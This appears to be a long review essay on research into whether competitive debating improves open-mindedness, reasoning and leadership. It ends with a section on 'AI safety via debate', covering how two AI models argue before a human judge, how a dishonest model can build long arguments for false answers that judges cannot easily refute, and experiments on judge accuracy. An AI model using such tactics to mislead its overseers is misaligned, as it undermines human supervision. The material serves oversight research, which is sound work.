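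In 1999, Budesheim and Lundquist held in-class debates in three courses and randomly assigned students to argue for or against their own view on an issue. Students who argued for their own view showed biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence more favorably when it supports what one already believes. Arguing against their own view reduced this tendency. Because the assignment was random, this is the best evidence that switching sides can make debaters more open-minded, although a classroom exercise is very different from years of tournaments.

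The experiment also supports critics of debating, since half of the students argued for what they already believed and read the evidence in a biased way. At a British Parliamentary tournament, a debater with an opinion on the motion will be assigned her own side about half the time. If the classroom result holds there, the tournament will loosen some of her opinions and entrench others. Policy debaters are better placed, because they argue both sides of the same motion. *Debate as an educational tool* argues for this reason that debaters who change sides many times are unlikely to polarise.

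### What Italian debaters reported

For *Il dibattito regolamentato come metodo per acquisire competenze*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Padua, De Conti studied students in a real competition. In 2010–11, 167 students from 12 secondary schools in the Veneto region joined a project that offered each team two months of training and at least three debates. The organisers chose the questions, such as whether cultural diversity is a threat, and told the teams in advance which side to defend.

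Afterwards, 63 of the students filled in a questionnaire. For each debate, they recalled their opinion beforehand and reported how the debate had affected it. The table compares cases in which a student's opinion was the same as the team's position with cases in which it was the opposite.

| Effect on the student's opinion | Identical to team's side (52 answers) | Opposite to team's side (44 answers) |
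|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 25 | 5 |
| Confirmed | 27 | 15 |
| Weakened | 0 | 19 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 5 |

The difference between the columns is far too large to be chance. No student who argued for her own opinion came away doubting it, while students who argued against theirs reported doubt in more than half of their answers. Winning or losing the debate made no detectable difference. Still, in 20 of the 44 cases where a student argued against her own opinion, it stayed the same or grew stronger. These students may have learned the objections to their view and then found answers to them.

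But De Conti asked students how much they had changed, and that kind of question produced apparent polarisation in the death penalty experiments. The students also had to remember opinions from months earlier. De Conti warns that people tend to remember their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. This may have happened here, since in 114 of 158 answers (72%) students remembered having leaned towards their team's side before the debate.

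That share is suspiciously high. Each debate had one team on each side, so about half of the students should have agreed with the side they had to defend, even if opinion on the question was lopsided. Students who disagreed with their side may have been less likely to take part or to answer. Or some may have persuaded themselves while preparing and then forgotten that they had ever disagreed. In that case, some of the students counted as already agreeing with their side had completely changed their minds.

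### Debaters and conflict

De Conti also tested the complaint that debating makes students combative. Before and after the following year's project, 87 debaters and 42 students who did not debate completed a 28-item questionnaire about how they handled conflicts with classmates. The questionnaire had five scales, each running from 1 to 5. One measured how much students favoured confrontation, such as refusing to budge from their point of view, and another how much they favoured working out a solution that suited everyone.

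Debaters' liking for confrontation fell from 3.41 to 3.22, and the comparison group's fell almost as much, from 3.14 to 2.97. De Conti treats the debaters' fall as a benefit of debating because only theirs was statistically significant, but the comparison group's fall missed significance largely because that group had half as many students. Perhaps teenagers become a little less combative over a school year whether or not they debate. The result does count against the fear that debating makes them more combative.

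The results for cooperation are more favourable to debating than De Conti's own analysis suggests. Debaters' scores rose from 4.08 to 4.21, while the other students' scores fell from 4.12 to 4.01. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but a rough calculation from the published figures puts the 0.24-point difference between them at about twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for significance. This is one result out of five, and the students were not randomly assigned, so it needs to be replicated. Students can also cooperate well without being open to changing their minds. In a third study in the thesis, debaters did not get better at identifying fallacies.

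### Few direct measurements

Studies that measure debaters' open-mindedness more directly are hard to find, as are studies of their intellectual humility or forecasting accuracy. In the thesis, De Conti listed open-mindedness among the benefits that people had attributed to debating but had not tested.

De Conti (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of competitive debate on participants' personal epistemologies*, examined a related topic, students' beliefs about knowledge. The study compared 101 students who had competed nationally with 79 who had never debated. Both groups answered questions about how they would research the rise in global temperatures for a writing competition. Their answers were scored for relativism, dogmatism, scepticism and "simplism", a superficial approach to gathering information. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the four.

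The data are too limited to establish De Conti's conclusion that debating does not promote relativism or superficiality. With groups of this size, a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance. De Conti also measured everyone just once, so the study could have missed a change if debaters started with firmer convictions than their classmates and became more relativist until they matched them. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a year or two of debating turns most teenagers into thorough relativists. It also suggests that debaters are not much less dogmatic than their classmates. *Epistemologia della complessità e formazione universitaria* (2026) outlines a further study by De Conti, which will test whether debate training changes university students' beliefs about knowledge.

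Other recent work on open-mindedness concerns people who are not competitive debaters. *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) reports that when people discussed a controversial subject with a partner who supplied good arguments, most did not change, but more became more open-minded than became less so. The questions were about people on the other side, such as whether they had good reasons for their position and whether they were intelligent and moral. A researcher could easily ask debaters the same questions in the first and last weeks of a season. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* (Hanel, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studied humility during debates, but it tested a psychological exercise, not the effect of practice.

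Debaters' own accounts are mixed. In *What I got from 1.5 years in slightly competitive debate*, a former member of a Dutch debating club says debating made him more open-minded. Someone who did a lot of British Parliamentary debating at college replied that it had neither helped nor hurt his reasoning.

An older 13-year survey by Rogers and Rennels, cited in the 2013 collection *What do we know about the world?*, found debaters more tolerant of other cultures than students without debate training. But people can be tolerant of others without being ready to revise their own beliefs, and students who take up debating may already be more tolerant.

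### An opened mind or a new bias?

The classroom experiment seems at first to conflict with the tournament field experiments. Arguing the other side appeared to reduce bias in the classroom, but in the tournaments it seemed to cause bias, because debaters' beliefs moved towards whichever side they had to defend.

If preparing for a debate moves people towards the side they were given, that could explain both moderation and entrenchment. Suppose Nadia and Tom have to oppose a motion to charge drivers for entering their city centre. Before preparing, Nadia is 80% sure that a charge would cut traffic by at least a tenth in its first year, and Tom is 30% sure. Afterwards, Nadia is 65% sure and Tom is 20% sure. Both have moved towards their assigned side, but a researcher who looked only at Nadia would say that debating had moderated her view, and one who looked only at Tom would say that it had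 entrenched his.

Opinions in De Conti's table follow this pattern, strengthening when they matched the assigned side and weakening when they didn't. But the tournament debaters, as a group, had no initial leaning that arguing an assigned side could correct, and their beliefs still shifted. So some of what looks like open-mindedness in Nadia is probably self-persuasion that happens to go against her old opinion.

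She may have become more open-minded as well. To find out, a researcher could show her two new studies of equal quality, one favourable to traffic charges and one unfavourable. If arguing against her own view had opened her mind, she would rate them about equally. If it had only moved her to the other side, she would rate the unfavourable one too generously.

### From 80% to 65%

Whether Nadia's drop from 80% to 65% is an improvement depends on how strong the evidence is. Under the lottery rule from the tournament experiments, moving to 65% lowers her chance of the prize from 96% to about 88% if the charge does cut traffic by a tenth, and raises it from 36% to about 58% if it doesn't.

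The table shows her average chance of winning for three strengths of evidence. "Evidence supports 60%" means that 60% of claims with evidence this good are true.

| Strength of the evidence | Stays at 80% | Moves to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports 60% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| Evidence supports 72.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Evidence supports 90% | 90.0% | 84.8% |

She has become more accurate if the correct answer is below 72.5%, the midpoint between her old and new answers, and less accurate if it is above. In all three rows she has moved by 15 points, and she would give the same answer to a questionnaire about whether the debate had weakened her opinion.

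So whether the exercise helped her depends on how she arrived at 80%. If she had read only leaflets from a campaign for cleaner air, and a fair reading of the evidence would have supported 60%, then arguing for her assigned side corrected a mistake. But if she had read a careful review of charges in many similar cities, and traffic had fallen by a tenth in nine out of ten of them, then she was already too cautious, and 15 minutes of thinking up objections made her estimate less accurate.

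This is also a problem for educational methods that count changes of mind as successes. In one programme, students read research from different viewpoints, discuss it, write an essay, debate a motion, and debate it again some months later. *What do we know about the world?* reports that nearly 33% of the students changed their attitude. The reading and repetition are sensible, but the 33% could include students who moved away from a well-supported view.

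One can also ask what Nadia would have had to discover to justify the drop. At 80%, she thinks the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. At 65%, she thinks it is about 1.9 times as likely. The change is right if what she came across was about 2.2 times as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true:

4 / 1.86 ≈ 2.2

Three plausible objections don't meet that standard. A competent debater can think of three objections to almost any policy, including the ones that work, so finding them tells her very little about this one. Hearing that a neighbouring city introduced the same charge and saw no change in traffic would tell her more, because she would be much less likely to hear that if such charges usually worked.

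A policy debater who spends months on a motion has many chances to find facts of this kind. A British Parliamentary debater can get new facts only from her partner, or later from the other teams. She may also remember something inconvenient that she had been ignoring, which would be a good reason to lower an estimate that left it out.

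## How goals, rules and adjudicators shape what debaters learn

When another team raises an inconvenient fact, a debater has to find a reply within minutes. If a friend raised the same fact over lunch, she might ask where it came from or say it had changed her mind. Some effects of debating could therefore come from arguing with people who disagree, which people also do in ordinary conversation, and others from trying to win.

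In *Arguing to Agree*, Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015) had people discuss capital punishment, asking some to persuade their partner and others to reach consensus. Everyone then wrote an essay supporting their own opinion. Those who had sought consensus were more likely to mention claims that challenged their position and to reconcile those claims with it. They also made more use of claims their partner had introduced.

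Everyone had the same essay assignment, so the goal of the conversation affected how people handled objections afterward. But people can mention an objection without being moved by it. Good debaters also raise objections to their own case so they can answer them first. And one essay written after one conversation can't show whether people form a lasting habit.

### What people do when they want to convince

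A study of school students suggests how the goal might have this effect. In *Arguing collaboratively*, Felton, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (2015) analysed 105 conversations about renewable energy between seventh-graders near Tarragona, Spain. They paired students who disagreed and randomly assigned them either to convince each other or to reach agreement. Students trying to convince their partner spent less time on each claim and more often closed off discussion. Those seeking agreement drew out their partner's ideas and built on them. In an earlier paper on this comparison, the students seeking agreement had also learned more and reasoned better.

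Suppose a student says that wind farms produce nothing on calm days. A partner who wants to win might answer that coal is dirty, which is true but doesn't settle the point about wind. If the partner wanted to reach agreement instead, they might ask how many calm days there are, and both students would learn something.

More experienced arguers may not need a goal of consensus to behave like this. In Felton and Crowell (2022), *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, 157 pairs who disagreed about capital punishment discussed it online, again with instructions either to persuade or to reach consensus. About half the pairs were first-year undergraduates, and the rest were law students or science PhD students. Undergraduates who were trying to persuade made more new claims than any other group, often without responding to what their partner had just said. The graduate students made new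 claims at about the same rate under both instructions. They were also more likely than undergraduates to restate their partner's argument and to ask for more detail.

The result about new claims is a little fragile, because Felton and Crowell tested for an interaction between goal and experience in nine kinds of move and found it in only one. Nine tests have roughly a 9% chance of producing at least one result that strong by luck. The graduate students had also chosen careers that involve argument and had got through admissions, so experience may not explain why they differed.

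If the result is right, though, wanting to persuade doesn't have to make people talk past each other. Finding out what someone thinks and why helps to persuade her. Competitive debaters have less reason to find this out about their opponents, because they only need to persuade the adjudicators.

Consensus has its own risks, because people can reach it by avoiding the subject they disagree about. Felton and Crowell cite a 2010 study by Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz in which undergraduates who were trying to persuade were more competitive and less collaborative, but also did more critical reasoning. In another study they cite, people who aimed to find common ground were prone to accept ideas without checking them.

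Essays and transcripts show how people argue, but not whether they reach better conclusions. *Dialogue vs. Debate* (Wald, Apalkova and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing truth-seeking by looking at the quality of decisions. People told to try to understand each other made better decisions than people told to convince each other, because they shared more information.

### Debate without a winner

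Some teachers assign sides but drop the contest. *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) describes a method for groups of four. Two students prepare the best case for a position, and the other two prepare the case against it. Each pair presents its case while the other takes notes, and then the pairs attack each other's arguments. Next they swap sides and present their opponents' case as forcefully as they can. Finally, all four stop advocating and write a joint report on what they now think.

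Johnson and colleagues pooled studies that compared this method with debates in which a judge decided who had presented best. The table shows some of the results, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Advantage over debate | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.40 | 6 |
| Reasoning | 1.35 | 1 |
| Taking the other side's perspective | 0.22 | 2 |
| Motivation to learn more | 0.45 | 5 |
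| Liking one another | 0.72 | 6 |

An advantage of 0.40 means the average student in a constructive controversy did better than about 66% of students who debated. But the six comparisons behind this figure varied a lot, and the striking result for reasoning comes from only one comparison. Johnson and colleagues were also evaluating a method they promote and use in all their classes.

Unlike debate, the method has no winner, but it also has students swap sides and write a report together. Policy debaters swap sides too, over a season, so they may already get part of the benefit.

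An earlier experiment included a group that didn't argue. Johnson and Johnson (1985), in *Classroom Conflict*, assigned 72 sixth-graders to constructive controversy, debate or individual study, partly at random. The controversy groups searched hardest for further information and reconsidered their positions most, followed by the debaters and then those who studied alone. So arguing seems to have helped, though less when it was a contest.

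In *Can Debate and Deliberation Reduce Partisan Divisions?*, McAvoy and McAvoy (2021) surveyed 165 high-school students on a civic education programme in Washington, DC, before and after they took part in both team debates and small-group discussions aimed at consensus. The students' views became more polarised after the debates and moved closer together after the discussions.

However, *Discussing Politics in Polarized Times* (McAvoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the debaters in this programme divided into like-minded teams. Most students therefore argued for what they already believed, which led students to read evidence in a biased way in Budesheim and Lundquist's classroom experiment. Assigning sides by lot would have made many of the programme's debaters argue the other side.

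The topics may matter too. In the examples McAvoy and colleagues give, students discussed a ban on assault weapons, on which they started out divided, but debated the carrying of concealed guns, on which most started near the middle. Students who start out divided have more room to converge, and less to move further apart, than students who start near the middle.

### Practice against real opponents

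These experiments lasted hours or weeks. *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking* (Kuhn and Crowell, 2011) reports on a programme that lasted several years. Two cohorts of young adolescents argued about social issues in typed conversations with their classmates. They then wrote essays alone on new topics, and their arguments were better than those in essays by students who had spent their time practising writing instead.

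This result is impressive because the comparison students had practised the very task they were tested on. Kuhn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Argue?* is that children have held conversations since they were very young and can see the point of them. A student writing an essay has nobody to point out an objection she has missed.

Having an opponent who disagrees seems to matter more than practice in arguing alone. Iordanou and Kuhn gave 127 young adolescents the same evidence about gas and solar energy and had them prepare for a whole-class debate. Students in one classroom prepared by arguing online with classmates who disagreed with them, while students in the other talked only to people on their own side. Those who had argued with opponents used evidence better in their final essays. The researchers randomised classrooms rather than individual students,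 so a difference between the classes could have contributed to this result.

Both groups were preparing for a contest, so the contest can't explain the difference between them. A British Parliamentary debater spends her 15 minutes of preparation much as the control students did, talking to one person who has to defend the same side. By the time she meets her opponents, everyone already has a case to defend.

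Teachers may also get some of the benefit by simply reminding students to consider evidence that doesn't fit their side. In *Learning by Arguing* (Iordanou, Kuhn and colleagues, 2019), this prompt did the most to teach students to address such evidence instead of ignoring it. Adjudicators could similarly ask each speaker for the best fact against her case, but she would then have a reason to offer a weak one.

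### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory that would explain why opponents are so useful. They argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to assess what others tell them, and that solitary thinking is a secondary use. On this view, people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons. They look for reasons on their own side and offer the first ones that seem good enough, since a listener will object if something is wrong. But they are more demanding of other people's reasons, and better at telling the good ones from the bad.

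Suppose two flatmates disagree about whether to buy a cheap second-hand car. One says it will save them money and doesn't bother to work out the insurance. The other doesn't want the car, so she immediately asks about the insurance. Neither has thought about the question fairly, but together they identify the cost that matters.

Dacey (2020) concludes that critical-thinking courses should teach students to choose and design the settings in which they argue, as well as to resist their own biases. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a student who wants to know whether her plan is any good should show it to someone who dislikes it, and shouldn't expect much from trying harder to be impartial.

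Listeners aren't impartial either. Edwards and Smith found that people worked harder to refute arguments they disliked. That scrutiny helps only if the listener accepts the argument when she can't find a flaw in it. The flatmate can do this, and may be glad to have a car. A debater also listens closely to her opponents, but she has to argue against them even when their argument is sound.

The theory is therefore kinder to debates than to debaters, and the people best placed to benefit are the listeners, as Mill thought.

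### What an adjudicator cannot reward

Since organisers choose balanced motions and most have no agreed answer, adjudicators can't simply reward the side that is right. An adjudicator who voted according to her own firm opinion on a motion would be rewarding teams for their luck in the draw. She can only assess how well the speakers argued the side they were given, including whether their reasons supported their conclusion and whether they answered their opponents.

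So nobody in the room scores a debater's judgement. Suppose Leila speaks for a carbon tax on the second proposition team at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC). The first proposition team has said that the tax would cut emissions by 20%. After hearing the opposition, Leila thinks 5% is more likely. Anyone trying to decide about the tax would benefit most from hearing her say that the first team's figure is four times too high. But her case has to be consistent with theirs, so she talks about the health benefits of clean air instead.

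The adjudicators can't give Leila credit for an estimate she kept to herself. Her doubts might even lower her score by a point or two, since Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters who believed their side scored slightly higher. Conceding something minor might help her, because ordinary voters like speakers who seem reasonable, but she would then be practising how to choose concessions that don't matter.

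Adjudicators have some influence over which habits win debates. If they give little weight to confident assertions without evidence, debaters will look for evidence. In American high-school debating, adjudicators often publish a "paradigm", a statement of how they decide rounds, and debaters read it before they speak. The National Speech and Debate Association's *Judge Paradigm Guide* (2024) asks adjudicators to be open-minded so that students can test ideas without fear of bias.

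### Why debaters talk so fast

A sensible rule can reward a bad habit, such as very fast delivery. Adjudicators generally leave it to the teams to answer each other, and in policy debate they usually treat an ignored argument as conceded. A team can therefore gain by speaking fast enough to make more arguments than its opponents have time to answer.

Suppose a speaker needs 40 seconds for each argument and her opponent needs 30 seconds for each reply. She can make 12 arguments in an eight-minute speech, and he can answer 10 in a five-minute rebuttal. If she talks twice as fast, she can make 24 arguments, and 14 go unanswered. If he also doubles his speed, he can answer 20. Both now have to talk fast to keep up, even if they would prefer not to.

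Speaking quickly lets teams raise more arguments, and an adjudicator who can follow them all hears more of the case for each side. But each argument gets less time, and a weak one may be worth including just because the other team has to answer it. Debaters learn to judge quickly which arguments they need to answer, which is a real skill, though most people outside tournaments don't treat silence as agreement.

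The undergraduates who tried to persuade each other about capital punishment also kept adding new claims. Felton and Crowell thought this was a novice's mistake, since it makes the other person harder to convince. Experienced tournament debaters do it because they need to convince a judge who keeps a list of each side's claims.

Adjudicators can discourage fast speaking. In a passage that Hot Air (2023) reprinted from an essay by the former debater James Fishback, an adjudicator uses their paradigm to ask students to "focus on clarity over speed". If enough adjudicators voted that way, speaking fast would no longer help debaters win.

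### Adjudicators who declare their politics

*At High School Debates, Debate Is No Longer Allowed* (Fishback, 2023) mainly argued that adjudicators at national tournaments were making students lose for taking the wrong political position. Fishback quoted the adjudicators' paradigms. One adjudicator promised to stop any round in which a debater called immigrants "illegal" and to give that debater the loss. Another, whom FIRE's *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?* also quotes, wrote that "before anything else, including being a debate judge, I am a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist".

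If debaters expect such an adjudicator to vote by her politics, switching sides loses much of its value. A student assigned to defend capitalism can still look for the best arguments, but she has no reason to use them. She may do better to find a Marxist argument for her side. That takes ingenuity, but it also comes close to the rhetoric that Socrates likened to pastry-making.

The quotations are evidence that some adjudicators wrote these things, but Fishback chose them to support his argument. Schraub (2023), a law professor and former debater, notes that Fishback runs a rival debating league and so has a reason to discredit the established one. A month after publishing the essay, The Free Press reported that more than a hundred coaches, parents and debaters had written to Fishback with similar experiences, but people who had never met a biased adjudicator had less reason to write.

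Fishback's complaint also concerns only one part of American debating. A coach replying to him on the Acton Institute's website thought he was right in a way about the national circuit, whose competitive tournaments favour a technical style unlike what parents and school administrators imagine. We can infer little from his complaint about a student who debates in her own city, and less about British Parliamentary debating, in which WUDC tells adjudicators to have no opinion on the motion.

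Nobody seems to have counted how common such paradigms are, though it wouldn't be difficult, since adjudicators post them on a public website, Tabroom. A researcher could read a random sample of 500 to estimate what share declare a political commitment, then check the results of those adjudicators' rounds to see whether they vote accordingly. An adjudicator may be fair despite announcing her politics, or unfair without posting anything.

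The count would now be harder to interpret, because the National Speech and Debate Association has started to restrict what adjudicators write. Its *Judge Paradigm Guide* (2025) objects to specific biases about the topic or the content of arguments, and says the association may change or remove paradigms that don't meet its standards. This may persuade some adjudicators to keep their politics out of their decisions. Others may only stop mentioning their politics, and debaters would then no longer be warned about those biases.

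### The Ethics Bowl

The Ethics Bowl avoids some of these incentives by letting teams decide their own positions instead of assigning them sides. Organisers send out a set of cases some weeks in advance, such as one about a hospital deciding whether to accept a donation from a tobacco company. At the event, a moderator asks one team a question about one of the cases. That team gives its answer and reasons, the other team comments, the first team replies, and the adjudicators then ask questions. The commenting team may agree with the answer and suggest a better reason for it, or raise a difficulty that both teams then try to solve.

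Ellis and Hovagimian prefer the Ethics Bowl because its adjudicators give points for clear reasoning and for taking other views seriously. An Ethics Bowl team can gain points by changing its answer after a good objection, while a debater who did the same would probably lose the round.

But it is still a competition. A team can prepare a few generous remarks about people who disagree, just as a debater can prepare a concession, and adjudicators will have trouble telling whether the remarks are sincere. Gascón's worry that people can follow a rule without sharing the value behind it also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because open-mindedness earns points.

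Research on other formats suggests the Ethics Bowl would have both advantages and disadvantages. Felton's experiments suggest students would listen better if they didn't have to defend a position to the end. But Budesheim and Lundquist's classroom experiment supports Rusk and Razzak's objection that students lose something if they never have to argue against their own view. A team of friends who all think the hospital should refuse the money may choose that answer within a minute and spend the remaining weeks improving their arguments for it.

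No published study appears to have compared the effects of the Ethics Bowl with those of competitive debating. The case for preferring the Ethics Bowl is plausible, but it is based on the event's rules and on experiments with other formats.

Some evidence comes from debates without winners. The charity Braver Angels, which tries to reduce political division, developed a format that *All the World is a (Debate) Stage* describes as a collective search for truth. The American Council of Trustees and Alumni, which helps to run such debates at universities, published Ifeanyuchukwu's (2025) survey of campus debates, *Can Listening Decrease Political Tension on Campus?* It compared the answers of 2,075 participants at ten colleges before and after the debates. People who took an active part became better listeners, and merely attending was not enough. But those who chose to speak may have been more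 interested in listening from the start, and the survey did not compare the format with competitive debate.

### Training people to be heard

The best experiments on debate training concern how it affects the impression people make. Lu, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned employees at a company to a debate course. Eighteen months later, those who completed it were about 12 percentage points more likely than the others to have moved into leadership roles, according to Lab Manager.

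That is a large effect for a nine-week course, but an imprecise one. If about half of the 471 employees took it, the margin of error would probably be seven or eight points either way. The word "completed" may also mean that the comparison left out people who dropped the course. If so, the remaining employees may have been unusually determined, and the random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

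The company experiment also couldn't show that debating itself made the difference, because the other employees got no training. Any course might have made people feel more confident or brought them to their managers' attention. The second experiment, with university participants, addressed this by adding a group trained in something other than debate. People with debate training still acted more assertively in a later group activity, and were more likely to emerge as leaders, than people with other training or none.

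Lu and colleagues measured assertiveness using ratings from the participants themselves, other members of their group, and coders who watched the activity. All three sets of ratings gave the same result, so it can't be explained only by trained participants reporting what they thought a debating course should have done for them. The effects did not differ significantly by gender, ethnicity, or whether people were born in the United States or abroad, although ruling out modest differences would take a very large sample.

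The evidence that assertiveness made people leaders is weaker than the evidence that the training worked, because nobody can randomly assign assertiveness by itself. Debate training may also have taught people to organise what they say, which would make them both seem more assertive and sound more like leaders. At the company, the researchers also asked about self-esteem, job satisfaction, commitment to the company and motivation to lead, partly to hide their interest in assertiveness, according to the supplement to *Breaking Ceilings*.

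The evidence from these experiments that debating changes a person's influence on others is stronger than the evidence from the school studies that it changes her thinking. In the Boston study, students had chosen to debate, and the gain in reading was small. Lu and colleagues assigned people at random and found an effect that the participants' colleagues could see.

A group benefits when people who tend to be right gain influence. Lu points out in Such Science's *Debate Training Boosts Leadership by Sharpening Assertive Communication* that emerging as a leader is different from being an effective one. Suppose an engineer knows that a bridge repair will take nine months but says nothing when her manager announces that it will take five. A debating course might get her to speak up, which would help the company. But the same course would also add to the influence of a colleague who is wrongly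 convinced that the repair can be done in three months.

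## Can people be trained to judge arguments made by AI?

The engineers' manager has to decide which engineer to believe, though she may know less about bridges than either of them. AI developers have a similar problem. They train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and when a question is too hard for the raters, they can rate a wrong answer that sounds right as highly as a correct one.

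*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to judge answers they may be unable to check themselves. In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, usually a person, decides between them. The judge may be able to see which answer holds up against objections from an opponent who knows as much as its defender.

### How an AI debate works

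Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, while each model's only objective is to be picked.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge hadn't thought about passports and didn't know about the express service, but she could follow each point once a model raised it.

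The models left out nearly everything else about the two places. That is acceptable if both models are strong players, because the first would have picked the objection it rated most likely to succeed. If that objection fails, the others would probably have failed too.

The same trick can shrink a very large calculation. Suppose a model claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, which is two too many. The judge can't count them all, but the opponent can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of those totals must be false, so the opponent picks a false one and asks for that half to be split again. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

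Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for debaters who play perfectly. A judge who can do only fast calculations could use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on its length. If she could only check one model's answers, she could settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, like a completed sudoku.

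AI debate, as originally proposed, differs from a tournament in two ways. The models choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. A model can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas a tournament team is penalized for ignoring the rest. In most experiments, however, researchers assign one model the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can count how often the judge picks correctly.

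### Is a lie harder to defend than to refute?

AI debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is wrong, a model can win as easily with a false answer as with a true one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which analyses AI debate mathematically, uses the term "debate error" for the gap between the answer a debate produces and the true answer.

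Irving and colleagues tested the assumption in informal games between people. Two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge could not. The debaters could talk and draw rectangles, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won. An honest debater might say that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Her opponent, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. She can then point out that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits him to more claims about the picture, and she can attack whichever is easiest to expose.

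They also tested software that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit it had named in advance, the software picked the true digit 88.9% of the time.

The assumption looks weaker when nobody can find the error in a dishonest argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found when people debated physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could give a long, many-step argument for a conclusion that both debaters knew was wrong, yet neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. A judge may be unable to tell such an argument from a long one that is sound.

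A debater may also argue for a wrong answer without lying, because he believes it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded four models' opinions on 145 contested questions, mostly moral dilemmas, before having them debate. An AI judge found the models more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, much as tournament debaters who believed their side got slightly higher scores. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debaters' beliefs, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment is about sincerity and can't show that arguing for the right answer gives a debater an advantage.

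### The search for superjudges

Even if honest debaters have better arguments available, the judge has to recognise them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, compare debate to an amplifier. If a judge is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, debate can help her reach conclusions well beyond what she could work out alone. But if she likes having her bias confirmed, the model that confirms it will win. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, though they call this an intuition and do not know whether people are above it.

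The hope of finding or training "superjudges" of AI arguments comes from Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Superforecasters stayed accurate for years and improved with practice. Even ordinary forecasters did better one or two years after brief training in probability.

Irving and Askell suggest several ways to identify good judges, such as comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people with more time. For training, they mention practice, peer review and drawing diagrams of arguments. They also ask whether someone who judges arguments well in one subject will do so in another. This matters because AI debate is meant to settle questions that have no known answers, so nobody will be able to check a judge's verdicts on them.

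Researchers therefore have to test judges on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. They also have to remove clues that an AI model wouldn't give, such as the extra time a person needs to make up a lie. Even then, a trial can easily go wrong. When Irving and Askell held an informal debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and so chose the liar, and the honest debater never realised what needed explaining.

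### From no benefit to 88%

The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The workers had 90 seconds with each story, too little to read it through. Some also saw extracts that writers had chosen, and others saw the extracts with a written argument for each of two answers. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

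These arguments didn't include replies to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges were 16 freelancers who had scored in the top half of 32 on a pilot test, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and rebuttals. The drop could easily be due to chance.

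Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as she liked. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and at least three of the others had also debated competitively for a year or more.

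The judges found the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single debater argues for one answer unopposed. The researchers gave the consultant the wrong answer about half the time, so that judges couldn't succeed just by trusting him. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-4 did the arguing instead, debate had no advantage (78%, compared with 80% for consultancy), partly because the model kept repeating quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

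This soon changed with better AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer version of GPT-4 and selected its most persuasive argument from 16 attempts. The judges, paid annotators who couldn't see the story, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

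In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, the judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When consultants, who argued unopposed, became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate.

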